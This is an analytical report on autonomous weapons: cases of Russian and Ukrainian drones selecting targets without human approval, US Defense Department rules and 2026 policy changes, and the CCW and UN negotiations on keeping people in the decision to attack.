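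By the US Department of Defense's definition, the Molniya was an autonomous weapon with a human out of the loop. It acted within limits of place and target type that people had set, but nobody could have stopped it. People picked the petrol station, so one could say that they chose the target and the software only chose where on it to aim, as many guided missiles do. But if the code lists propane tanks as a type of object to attack, the drone might equally have dived at a tank behind a restaurant next door.

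The case also suggests how CSIS's two statements about Russian autonomy can both be true. CSIS says nobody has fielded complete autonomy, in which a drone would receive a goal and work out everything else, including its route. The Molniya falls well short of that, but a drone can choose its target without planning its own mission.

#### Other Russian drones

Russia had tested self-targeting on another drone, the V2U, for months before it began AI-guided flights with the Molniya in May 2026. Ukraine's military intelligence took a V2U apart and found the same type of Nvidia computer. The drone has been in combat since February 2025, and *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (McAuliffe, 2026) reports that variants recovered in late 2025 had no outside communications. Ukrainian intelligence also said that seven V2Us attacked a civilian area as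 a swarm, but drones can arrive together without coordinating.

Ukrainian officials have also reported the Nvidia computer in two larger weapons: the MS001, a version of the Shahed attack drone, and the S-71M cruise missile. A general said that it lets the MS001 recognise objects. But the same computer can also be used to navigate by comparing the landscape with a map, and a missile that uses it only for that is still flying to a target that people selected.

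According to McAuliffe, there is no reliable count of AI-guided drones, but they reportedly make up a small share of the millions in use. Sheehan cites a Ukrainian intelligence estimate that Russia launched 30 to 50 V2Us a day in 2025. Putin said that April that Russia had made 1.5 million drones of all kinds in the past year, or about 4,100 a day. If both figures are right, V2Us amounted to roughly 1 per cent of production.

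#### Ukraine's own tests

Zhluktenko said in August 2026 that systems on the battlefield largely keep a human in the loop. But Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, claims that around mid-2024 ten Ukrainian drones cut their communications near the town of Chasiv Yar, searched for Russian soldiers and killed some of them. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) noted on 17 August that Kyiv had not confirmed this and officially fields no such weapons.

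A week later, the Times quoted Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently lost his post as defence minister. He said that Ukrainian quadcopters had killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024, and that Ukraine had recently tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. This makes Kokhanovskyy's story more believable, but Fedorov may have been describing the same test or heard of it from the same people. If the accounts are true, they go further than the Zaporizhzhia case because the machines were searching for people.

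| Claim | Where the evidence comes from | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A Molniya chose its own target in Zaporizhzhia in 2026 | Recovered hardware and readable code, described in a press report | How many Molniyas carry the software |
| V2Us find and attack targets alone | Recovered hardware, with official statements on numbers and swarms | Whether versions with a wireless link waited for approval |
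| The MS001 recognises objects | Recovered hardware, with an official statement on its purpose | Whether it chooses targets or only navigates |
| Ukrainian quadcopters killed soldiers autonomously in 2024 | A former minister's statement in a press report | Where it happened, and within what limits |
| Ten drones hunted soldiers near Chasiv Yar | A drone maker's claim | Whether it happened as he describes |
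| Kargu-2s hunted soldiers in Libya | An official UN report that the maker denies | Whether any acted alone, and whether anyone died |

### A gun for the US Marines

In July 2026 the US Marine Corps selected the Bullfrog, a system that automatically detects and tracks drones and aims a firearm at them. *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, a JURIST commentary by the law lecturer Elliot Winter, presents it as an example of an autonomous weapon already in the field. His description doesn't establish that the Bullfrog is autonomous, because a weapon can detect, track and aim automatically while an operator still chooses the target. Winter does not say whether a marine must approve each shot, so the Bullfrog could be anything from an aiming aid to a gun that can fire on its own, like the Phalanx.

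The risk to bystanders would also differ from that of a ship's gun. Bullets that miss a drone over a town could hit people on the ground, and approving each shot would give a marine a chance to consider what lies behind the target.

In 2025, STM announced a version of its Kargu drone that homes in on radio signals and can find the pilot of an enemy drone. It works on the same principle as the Harpy, but its target can be a person holding a transmitter. STM calls the weapon "fully autonomous" in its press release but adds that in a field test it dived at its target "under operator control".

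### Why outsiders can rarely tell

STM's two phrases can both be true, because the same drone can wait for approval on one mission and attack without it on the next. It will look the same in a photograph or a parade either way. A maker also has reasons to describe its product differently to different audiences. Buyers may pay more for a weapon that works under jamming, but few companies want to hear that their machine killed someone no person had chosen.

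In a 2017 survey, SIPRI could not establish from public sources whether 31 of the 130 armed systems with targeting software could attack without a person's approval. Brochures and tests might show what a weapon can do, but it is harder to find out whether a crew used the automatic mode on a particular night.

If a drone's wreckage shows that it had no antenna or cable, nobody could have approved its attack after launch. If it had one, the wreckage doesn't show whether anyone did, because the pilot may have chosen the target, lost the link after marking it, or never used the link. A drone that flies without a data link may also leave no operator logs or video, according to Small Wars Journal. The explosion may destroy the computer, and a software update can change what next week's drones can do.

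The Zaporizhzhia case was unusually easy to investigate because the drones had no antennas and their code was readable. Russia could make the next case much harder by encrypting the modules. Investigators who look only at the drone may also miss how the target was chosen. CSIS points out that software at a headquarters will soon be able to select a target and assign it to a weapon without a person in the loop. An ordinary drone could then carry out the order, and its wreckage would not show whether a person or a program had given it.

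### What moved the work to machines

Of the four pressures towards autonomy, speed came first, with the automatic modes of defensive guns long before the war in Ukraine.

Jamming has caused the most change in this war by giving both armies a reason to put a computer on the drone itself, first to navigate by comparing camera pictures with stored maps and then to finish an attack without a link to an operator. In a small share of drones, the computer also seems to choose the target, mostly from among objects at a place people have selected. The reports of drones that searched for soldiers rely on statements by a developer and a former minister.

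The shortage of people has had less effect so far. Ukraine hopes that one operator will eventually control many drones, and its small swarms are a step toward that. But according to CSIS, a typical strike still takes several people for one drone.

The hardest cases to find are those in which one side dropped human approval because it expected the other to do so. If Kokhanovskyy's test took place in mid-2024, it came before the V2U's first known use in combat. Ukraine kept using pilots for most of its drones for more than a year after Russia began using V2Us. Ukraine's recent tests in Crimea may be a response to the V2U, though Russian jamming alone would have been enough reason to run them.

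## What do the military powers' own rules require, and is competition changing them?

Written rules can reveal more than a drone's wreckage about why an army stopped waiting for human approval, because officials who change rules usually give reasons. The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. It is the source of the Pentagon's definitions of autonomous weapons. According to Garamone's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), an article on a Pentagon website, the revision reflected advances in technology and changes in the department's structure and the security environment, but the core of the directive stayed the same. The "security environment" may well include rivals, but if they were one of the reasons for the revision, they led to little change in the directive.

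### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A 2018 US government white paper, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), calls "appropriate" a flexible term, since the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. The *Defense Primer* adds that human judgement here means broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, rather than manual control.

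The Pentagon's standard requires a human in command, and the Pentagon decides for each weapon whether someone must also be in or on the loop. A commander who sends a loitering munition to search a valley for an hour can meet the standard without approving its final dive at a target.

The directive explains how officials can approve autonomous weapons, and it does not require a person in the loop. The Congressional Research Service states that American policy prohibits neither developing nor using lethal autonomous weapons. Many people believe that the directive does require a person in the loop, and Pentagon officials have encouraged the belief. One told the news site NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that the department maintains in the directive that "a human operator has always been in the loop" when it uses autonomous capabilities.

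It is harder to find out what the Pentagon has approved. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues that the directive, read naturally, means the American military does not currently authorise any fully autonomous offensive weapon. That goes further than the directive's text, which leaves the decision on each weapon to a review. When DefenseScoop asked about particular weapons for *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a spokesperson said the department could not comment on their reviews. Congress has since ordered an annual report on which lethal autonomous weapons the United States has approved and deployed, but the report goes to the defence committees and the public may never see it.

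#### Testing

The directive is stricter about testing than about approval. Testers must show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. The weapon must also finish its attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get further input from an operator. The armed services must certify that operators are trained to exercise judgement, and must teach them what the weapon can and cannot do.

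These rules address several problems seen in the Patriot shootdowns, such as crews who did not know how their system could go wrong. They still accept some risk. The US Department of Defense defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and notes that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never attacking.

Software updates make testing harder. After a weapon's first operational tests, engineers must check that any further change has not weakened its critical safety features. That works for software that stays fixed between updates. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* points out that a system that keeps learning after deployment may meet conditions nobody tested, and that an enemy can use camouflage or deception to distort what it learns. Under the directive, the military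 would have to test such a weapon again after each significant change, but it could not do so for changes that happened during a mission.

#### Senior review and its exemptions

Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the armed forces field them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times, joined by the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. Among other things, they check that the design allows for appropriate judgement, that it takes account of risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon.

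The directive exempts several kinds of weapon. The examples in this table are illustrations:

| Weapon and intended use | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| A missile that attacks only the targets an operator has selected | No |
| A supervised gun that defends a crewed ship against a missile attack | No |
| A supervised gun that defends an uncrewed vessel against attacking drones | No |
| An autonomous device that disables equipment without lethal or physical force | No |
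| A supervised gun that selects and attacks people approaching a base | Yes |
| A munition that searches a valley for tanks and attacks them without approval | Yes |

The exemptions for defensive guns cover only weapons that an operator supervises and that fire only at objects. A gun that protects a staffed base or a crewed ship or vehicle must also be meant for attacks that leave little time to respond or arrive in overwhelming numbers, so the rule already took the need for speed into account. The directive sets no such condition for guns that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels. A gun that nobody supervised would need the review even if it fired only at missiles.

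The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on how the military intends to use a weapon, even if the weapon can do more. According to Just Security, the American company Anduril designed its Altius drone to carry out a whole mission under an operator's supervision, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision to attack. If the military intended to use such a drone only with an operator making that decision, it could skip the senior review. A commander in the field would then need approval from the senior officials to switch to autonomous attacks, although the drone itself might need only a new setting.

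The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver does not cover the directive's separate rules on testing or its standard of human judgement. The defence act for the 2026 budget year requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about every waiver.

#### What the directive leaves unclear

During a mission, it can become unclear whether a person or the weapon is selecting the targets. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a formation of tanks which aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. The formation is a "specific target group", so the swarm is semi-autonomous. By the time it arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group a person selected or are now choosing their own targets.

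The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons. A program that recommends targets to an officer therefore seems to fall outside it, even though the program may have more influence than the missile on who is killed. CSIS proposes treating the whole chain from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system. This would close the gap, but it would make the review much larger, because almost every program at a headquarters contributes to that chain.

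### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its doctrine on how the armed forces choose what to attack. The document is unclassified but has not been released. Bloomberg reviewed it and described it in a June report that NDTV republished. A new chapter on the future contrasts current practice, in which a person initiates actions, with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In weapons policy terms, that would move people from in the loop to on the loop.

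The chapter also predicts that the speed of future war, together with adversaries' advances in AI, "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". Two of the four pressures towards autonomy, speed and expectation, are thus given as reasons for taking people out of the loop. This is a forecast. The doctrine does not order anyone to remove human approval, and an autonomous weapon would still have to pass the tests and reviews in the directive.

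Other passages are more cautious. The doctrine warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, holds commanders responsible for obeying the law of war, and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them. An appendix on the history of automation in targeting says that automation cannot replace human thinking.

It is also unclear how far the current administration's views explain the change. A Joint Staff spokesperson attributed the new version to several years of work that drew on exercises and wargames. The department updated the doctrine in September 2024, before Donald Trump returned to office, but the latest public version dates from 2018, so outsiders can't compare the new wording with the wording it replaced.

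Asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", and that its AI technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets. This describes current practice, so it can be true even if the doctrine forecasts something different. But a Phalanx gun in automatic mode does select and strike targets, so the official's statement is accurate only if the department does not count the gun's computer as AI. The official also didn't say which decisions are "critical".

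### The order for a new directive

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that. According to CSIS, this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. More than ten years passed between the first version and the 2023 one. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology could be out of date within six months. A yearly review could keep the testing rules current, but it would also give those who want to loosen the directive a new chance every year.

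Trump's memorandum accuses competitors of deploying AI and autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". That presents oversight as something that distinguishes the United States from its rivals, but the same passage complains that bureaucracy under earlier presidents slowed the adoption of AI. The memorandum orders officials to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and does not say whether the senior review is one of them.

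The memorandum also requires military AI to be "controllable", which it defines as being able to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". An officer who saw a drone dive at the wrong truck and then grounded the other drones would have taken corrective action. A new directive could therefore satisfy the memorandum without requiring that a person approve an attack, or even be able to stop the first one.

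#### Gallego's objections

Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, a week after the order. Gallego (2026) argued that weaker safeguards or a disrupted review process could lead to accidental attacks on American troops, allies and civilians in countries that host American forces. Those countries might then stop the United States from using their bases and airspace. An adversary would therefore have a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into making such an attack.

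This argument is stronger than a general plea for caution because it makes competition a reason to test carefully. A rival could benefit from America's haste even without better drones. Gallego had no evidence that the new directive would weaken anything, since nobody outside the government had seen a draft. He sent six questions, including whether the Pentagon had assessed this threat and whether its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm, and asked for answers by 26 June. About a week after writing, he told NOTUS that he had not heard back.

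Michael Horowitz, whose work on military AI and escalation is discussed above, was less worried. The Biden administration had assigned him to update the directive in 2022. He told NOTUS that his team wrote it to suit new technologies and that he trusts the military to put reliability first. He would still like Congress to write into law that people have the central role in decisions to use force.

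#### Has the new directive appeared?

The 90-day deadline passed on 3 September. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) still cited the 2023 directive as the rule on 16 September, and no revised text was public by 4 December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued a directive without publishing it. The law requires the defence secretary to notify the defence committees of a change within 30 days and explain the reasons, but the notice need not be public.

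The 2023 text therefore remains the best guide to the American rule. No published document supports either claims that the United States has already dropped its standard of human judgement or assurances that the new version will keep it.

### The Senate's attempt to write the rule into law

On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the yearly defence policy bill that would write much of Directive 3000.09 into law. A defence secretary can replace a directive, but a law would bind him and his successors. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that most of the wording came from two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and that the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons.

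The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that operators must be able to supervise a system and to intervene or end its operation. Each system must have a fail-safe that allows manual control, and must keep records of how it selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in one place, which would help engineers find a fault that every copy of a weapon shares.

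These requirements could restrict weapons more than the directive does. For example, nobody can supervise a munition after launch if it flies without a radio link. It might still meet part of the requirement if a timer that ends its search counts as a way to end its operation. But if the operator must have a live connection, the law would rule out the weapons that armies want most when radio signals are jammed.

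NOTUS objects that the bill does not spell out what human judgement would look like. The objection is fair even with the additions, because they mostly concern what a system must be able to do. A weapon could have a stop button and perfect records, but its operator could still lack the time and independent information needed to use the button well.

The committee's draft is strictest on nuclear weapons. It prohibits the use of autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate one, and this limit does not depend on what other countries do. The draft does not include Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets.

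The House committee's version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon, which would have to consider many of the same issues when it updates its directive. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, which puts Reed in line to chair the Senate committee from January. If the current Congress does not pass the provisions before it ends on 3 January, the new one will have to start again, and Reed, who helped write them, will be in a stronger position.

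### A command for autonomous warfare

On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, that would build and supply autonomous and robotic systems for all the armed forces. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, he argued that the pace of war was changing faster than the process that supports it, that technology had made precise strikes cheap, and that the United States needed both quality and quantity. None of these reasons was that a rival had taken people out of the loop.

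The command does not exist yet. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the president can create it himself, but the Senate must confirm its commander. It adds that some of the budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may need a new law. The Senate committee's bill would create a similar command with more limited purchasing powers. Meanwhile, a Pentagon office is preparing the plan under the name Project Agincourt. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the project's leaders aim to choose a commander by 7 January and to have a first working version of the command by 1 October 2027.

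Their memo describes the mission as building uncrewed systems quickly and cheaply and "winning the cost exchange", or forcing the enemy to spend more than the United States does. That mission does not determine who approves an attack, since a command could buy a million drones and still require a person to choose every target.

It may still affect human approval indirectly. Hegseth's project is to develop a way of buying weapons that emphasises rapid testing and fielding, and the US Army wants to speed up the fielding of several systems, including what it calls "autonomous fires", by the 2028 budget year. The senior review applies to a type of weapon, so the number of copies would not slow it down, but frequent changes might. Officials must review a weapon again if its algorithms, targets or surroundings differ substantially from what they approved. A drone whose makers rewrite its software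 every few weeks to keep up with an enemy could soon need another review, unless officials interpret "substantially" leniently.

#### Can the Pentagon apply its own rules?

An unchanged rule can also lose its effect if nobody has the time or staff to apply it. Liang reports that the Pentagon's proposed budget would cut the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation by two-thirds. Under Directive 3000.09, this office sets standards for realistic tests of autonomous weapons, and the Senate's bill would give it more to do.

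In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a review of how the Pentagon follows its principles for responsible AI. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) summarises it. The auditors surveyed ten officials, each involved with a different weapon or tool, out of more than 300 AI projects:

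- Six said that their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations.
- Four said that the requirements for their system were not aligned with the principles.
- Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment.

The division that manages education about the principles had permission to hire ten people in 2023. In February 2026 only three posts were filled, and the auditors thought the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.

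Ten projects cannot represent 300, and some of the ten were at an early stage or were not weapons. The principles come from a 2021 memo and are not binding rules. But Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to verify that someone is monitoring an autonomous weapon for changes that could make it fail. That may be hard to verify if teams elsewhere in the Pentagon don't know who will watch their systems.

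### Other governments

China accepts that some autonomous weapons are unacceptable, but defines them very narrowly. It listed five features of lethal autonomous weapons in a 2018 paper for the CCW talks, and in 2022 it used them to describe the weapons it considers unacceptable. Such a weapon is lethal, carries out its whole task without human intervention, cannot be stopped once it has started, kills regardless of the conditions and the target, and learns in ways that go beyond what people expect.

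The wording suggests that a weapon must have all five features to fall into the category, and hardly any army would want such a weapon. The Molniya drone that hit the block of flats in Zaporizhzhia would fall outside it, because the drone carried a list of the kinds of object it could attack and so did not attack regardless of the target. A weapon with a working recall command would also fall outside it. China could support a ban on these terms and still build weapons that choose targets without anyone's approval.

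The British Ministry of Defence achieved something similar with its strict 2017 definition. Its 2022 AI policy instead requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, a standard about as flexible as the American one. The policy never reserved target selection for people, so letting AI select targets, as a 2026 report said Britain may do, would not necessarily breach it. Whether this would be a real change depends on what the people involved could still foresee and stop.

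The Israeli army's best-known assurances concern software that recommends targets, such as Lavender. The army said analysts had to verify each of Lavender's targets independently, a check that people make before they approve a strike. That assurance does not cover a munition such as the Harpy, which finds its target after launch.

Some weapons used in the war in Ukraine are more autonomous than official descriptions suggest. Kyiv's official position that it fields no fully autonomous weapons is hard to reconcile with its former defence minister's account. The Molniya drone is good evidence of what Russian forces were willing to do, but it cannot show whether Moscow relaxed a rule first, or why.

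### How often is a rival the reason?

The American documents differ in the reasons behind them and in what they do to human approval:

| Document or plan | Main reasons | Effect on human approval |
|---|---|---|
| Directive of 2023 | Technology, the department's structure, the security environment | The core standard did not move |
| Targeting doctrine of April 2026 | Speed and adversaries' advances in AI | Foresees less approval, but does not order it |
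| NSPM-11 | Bureaucracy, competitors' use of AI | Unknown until the new directive appears |
| Senate committee's bill | Unease about the Pentagon's revisions | Would require supervision and a way to stop |
| Autonomous Warfare Command | The pace of war, cost and quantity | None directly |

Only the April doctrine explicitly names rivals as a reason to take people out of the decision. This is consistent with earlier statements by senior officials, who have said, according to the Congressional Research Service, that the United States may be "compelled" to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. This is how a state reasons in the middle version of the two-state game, where it would keep human approval if it trusted its rival to do the same. American restraint therefore depends partly on intelligence about foreign software, which is very hard to get right.

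The reasons officials give are imperfect evidence of their real ones. Officials who want fewer reviews gain support by pointing to China or Russia, whether or not either country influenced them. Conversely, Hegseth may have been thinking of China when he spoke of quantity. The dates of waivers could help show whether competition caused them. If the deputy secretary began to waive senior reviews soon after a rival fielded a similar weapon, and only for that kind of weapon, competition would be the likely cause. If waivers followed jamming on a particular front, the loss of communications would be a better explanation. The defence committees should receive the notices they need to make that comparison.

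## Could an international agreement keep people in the decision to attack?

A government that would keep people in the decision if its rivals did the same has an obvious use for an agreement with them. Such an agreement would add to the law of war, which already covers every attack, whichever weapon carries it out. That law places three main duties on those who plan and decide attacks:

- Distinction: they may aim attacks only at combatants, at civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting, and at military objectives.
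- Proportionality: they may not attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
- Precautions: they must do everything feasible to verify the target and limit civilian harm, and must call off an attack if it becomes clear that it would break either of the other rules.

They also may not attack combatants who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight.

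These duties bind people and states, since a drone cannot break the law. But none of them limits how far ahead of a strike a person can make the judgement, or requires anyone to approve the strike itself. Planners who send a missile at one building weigh the harm to the people near it, but a commander who sends a munition to spend an hour searching for targets has to weigh the harm for every target it might find. Lawyers can reasonably disagree about when that becomes too much to foresee.

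Russia told a preparatory meeting in Geneva in September 2026 that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. The United States wanted to spell out how existing rules apply, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. At the same meeting, Austria called for legal clarity to avoid a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations". Other governments see a gap in accountability because the law binds states and individuals but not machines, as Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the expert talks, explained in a Reuters report carried by ThePrint.

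Austria's argument is more persuasive. Under existing law, a state has to answer for what its weapons do, even if a court finds no individual who intended the harm. But the law doesn't settle whether a commander may authorise a search lasting an hour or a month, and a government that wants the longer search can interpret the law to permit it.

### Ban some weapons, restrict the rest

The best-known proposal for new rules, from the Red Cross, would ban autonomous weapons that target people directly or whose effects people cannot predict. It would restrict all others by type of target, area, duration, situation and scale (ICRC, 2026). Stop Killer Robots wants much the same, including a ban on weapons that people cannot meaningfully control.

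The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives wording for the ban on targeting people. The ban would cover any weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents a person. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not risk hitting civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also warns that police forces might use these weapons and that armed groups and criminals might acquire them.

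The Red Cross would allow the remaining weapons to attack only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. Other objects become military objectives only through their use, purpose or location. For example, a civilian bus may be a lawful target while it is carrying troops and an ordinary bus again an hour later, but a munition that received its instructions while the troops were aboard would not detect the change.

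The proposal would affect some weapons already in use much more than others. A Phalanx gun firing at missiles and a Harpy diving at a military radar could remain legal, within limits on time and place. The Russian Molniya that apparently aimed at propane tanks beside a petrol station would break the rule on targets. The Ukrainian quadcopters that reportedly hunted soldiers in autonomous mode would fall under the ban. A drone that homes in on an enemy pilot's radio signal would be a harder case, because its sensor detects a transmitter rather than a person, but a person is holding the transmitter.

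A munition could still search a valley for tanks and attack one without anyone's approval. The proposal therefore guarantees a human in command, but a human in the loop only when the target is a person or an object such as the bus. Critics can fairly point out that tank crews die just as surely as soldiers on foot. The Red Cross would have to answer that software can recognise a tank far more reliably than it can recognise a person who is still fighting. Drones that could find infantry by themselves would be very useful under heavy jamming, which is why campaigners want the ban and why armies will find it hard to accept.

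### What the experts agreed in September

States negotiate on these weapons through a treaty called the CCW. Its group of governmental experts spent 30 days in formal meetings over three years on "a set of elements of an instrument". The word "instrument" deliberately covers both a binding treaty and a non-binding declaration. The group adopted the elements by consensus in the early hours of 5 September 2026, which counted as 4 September because the chair had proposed to "stop the clock" so that delegates could finish.

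According to the United Nations transcript of that session, the chair first recorded that the group understood its definition to depend on what a system is capable of doing, whatever its designers intended. A weapon is choosing its own targets if people have only named a class of targets, but not if they have picked out a particular formation for attack. This is stricter than the Pentagon's directive, which exempts a weapon from senior review if the military intends to use it only against targets an operator has selected.

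Drafts had called for "context-appropriate human judgment and control". American and Turkish delegates referred to the concepts in the final text as "control and human judgment", which the group considered necessary for complying with the law that applies in armed conflict. The order matters because "human" expressly describes only the judgment in the delegates' phrase. Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged states that same week to attach the word to both nouns. Italy's delegate added that people may exercise judgment and control "directly or indirectly".

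Türkiye recorded an even looser reading. It said the phrase creates no new legal standard, does not require constant direct human control, and lets a weapon act autonomously within mission parameters that a person has authorised. Other states need not share that reading, but a government that adopted it could send out the valley munition and say it had complied with the elements.

According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the advocacy group Article 36 argued in 2025 that such terms are an "overarching shorthand" that needs specific rules to give it substance. Several of those rules were cut in the final week of the talks. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that, after pressure from Russia, the United States and others, the final text no longer mentioned predictability, reliability, explainability,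 traceability or ethics, and no longer covered the design and development of weapons. France later said the text still lacked, among other things, limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission parameters.

American and Russian diplomats also had the group delete a requirement that people review military targets identified by AI before an attack, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*. Of the reported deletions, this one came closest to requiring a human in the loop. The requirement would also have covered programs that recommend targets to an officer, which most of the debate on autonomous weapons leaves out.

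| Question | Experts' elements | Red Cross position |
|---|---|---|
| What must people do? | Exercise control and judgment, directly or indirectly | The same, with detailed measures for putting it into practice |
| May a weapon target people by itself? | No specific ban | Never |
| Which objects may it attack? | Any that the law of war allows | Only those that are military by nature |
| Must people understand the weapon? | They must be able to understand its use and anticipated effects | Yes, and it must also be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable |
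| Would the rules bind? | Not by themselves | Yes, through a treaty |

The Red Cross had criticised the July draft for lacking the two rules on targets, but still called it a strong enough basis for negotiations. Human Rights Watch said the weaker text that followed was also a strong enough basis. Both groups probably took this position for tactical reasons, because negotiators could try to strengthen a weak text that Russia and the United States had already accepted. Getting even that far had taken more than ten years.

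### The November conference

The elements went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. Support for negotiating had grown quickly. Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* reports that 42 states, including France and Germany, said in a joint statement in September 2025 that the draft was ready for negotiation. A year later, 76 states wanted negotiations on a binding treaty, including a majority of the CCW's members (70 of 128). By the end of the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 states in favour of a treaty.

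Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted states to agree a binding treaty within a year, according to the Guardian, as relayed by RBC-Ukraine. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots had also asked for a one-year mandate. The United States suggested five years. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch rejected that idea, saying states can agree a treaty in 15 months.

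However, the CCW decides by consensus, so any member can block a proposal even if a majority supports it. Russia, the United States and Israel opposed binding commitments, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Russia's objections to the rules of procedure also forced several formal meetings to be cancelled. According to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, diplomats told the Guardian that the Russians stalled deliberately and in bad faith, whereas the Americans looked for a text that everybody could accept. These accusations come from frustrated negotiators, but they are consistent with the cancelled meetings.

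Other countries' positions are less clear. The Guardian listed Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye among those that preferred a non-binding agreement. Yet France had said in September that the next mandate could be to negotiate an instrument, and that it would work with any mandate that won consensus. It may have wanted negotiations without insisting that the result be binding. China said it supported or was open to a new protocol, but it defines unacceptable weapons so narrowly that a protocol using its definition might restrict it little. Ukraine was also open to a protocol, although it is fighting a war in which both sides have reasons to automate.

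Delegates reached a compromise on 21 November. The experts will spend 2027 and 2028 working out an instrument on how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons. In 2028 they will recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Because they work by consensus, each opponent of binding rules will have a second chance to block them.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement", but it fell short of Secretary-General António Guterres's goal of a binding instrument by the end of 2026. She told reporters that the route to one is "still open", according to Anews. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, and Nicole van Rooijen, who heads Stop Killer Robots, said the delay "puts civilians and humanity at risk". Infocom reports that a diplomat from a country that wants new law called the result disappointing but said it could have been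 much worse. That seems about right. The new mandate is for an instrument, while the previous one was only for its elements, but it does not commit the main military powers to accept any limit they dislike.

#### The vote in New York

A treaty has much more support in the United Nations General Assembly in New York, where no state has a veto. In October 2026 the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved a resolution calling for the negotiation of an instrument, with the support of 163 states. In December 2024 the full Assembly had adopted an earlier resolution by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, according to CIVICUS, an alliance of civil society groups. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against that resolution, which only set up informal consultations.

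Not all of the 163 states are committed to a ban. About 95 states wanted a treaty in Geneva, and most of the gap exists because many states will vote for "an instrument" but won't promise to accept binding rules. The Assembly could still use such a majority to open negotiations itself, and Stop Killer Robots named the Assembly as a possible forum before the conference. Opponents could not stop those talks, but they would not have to sign the treaty, and they include some of the states whose weapons matter most.

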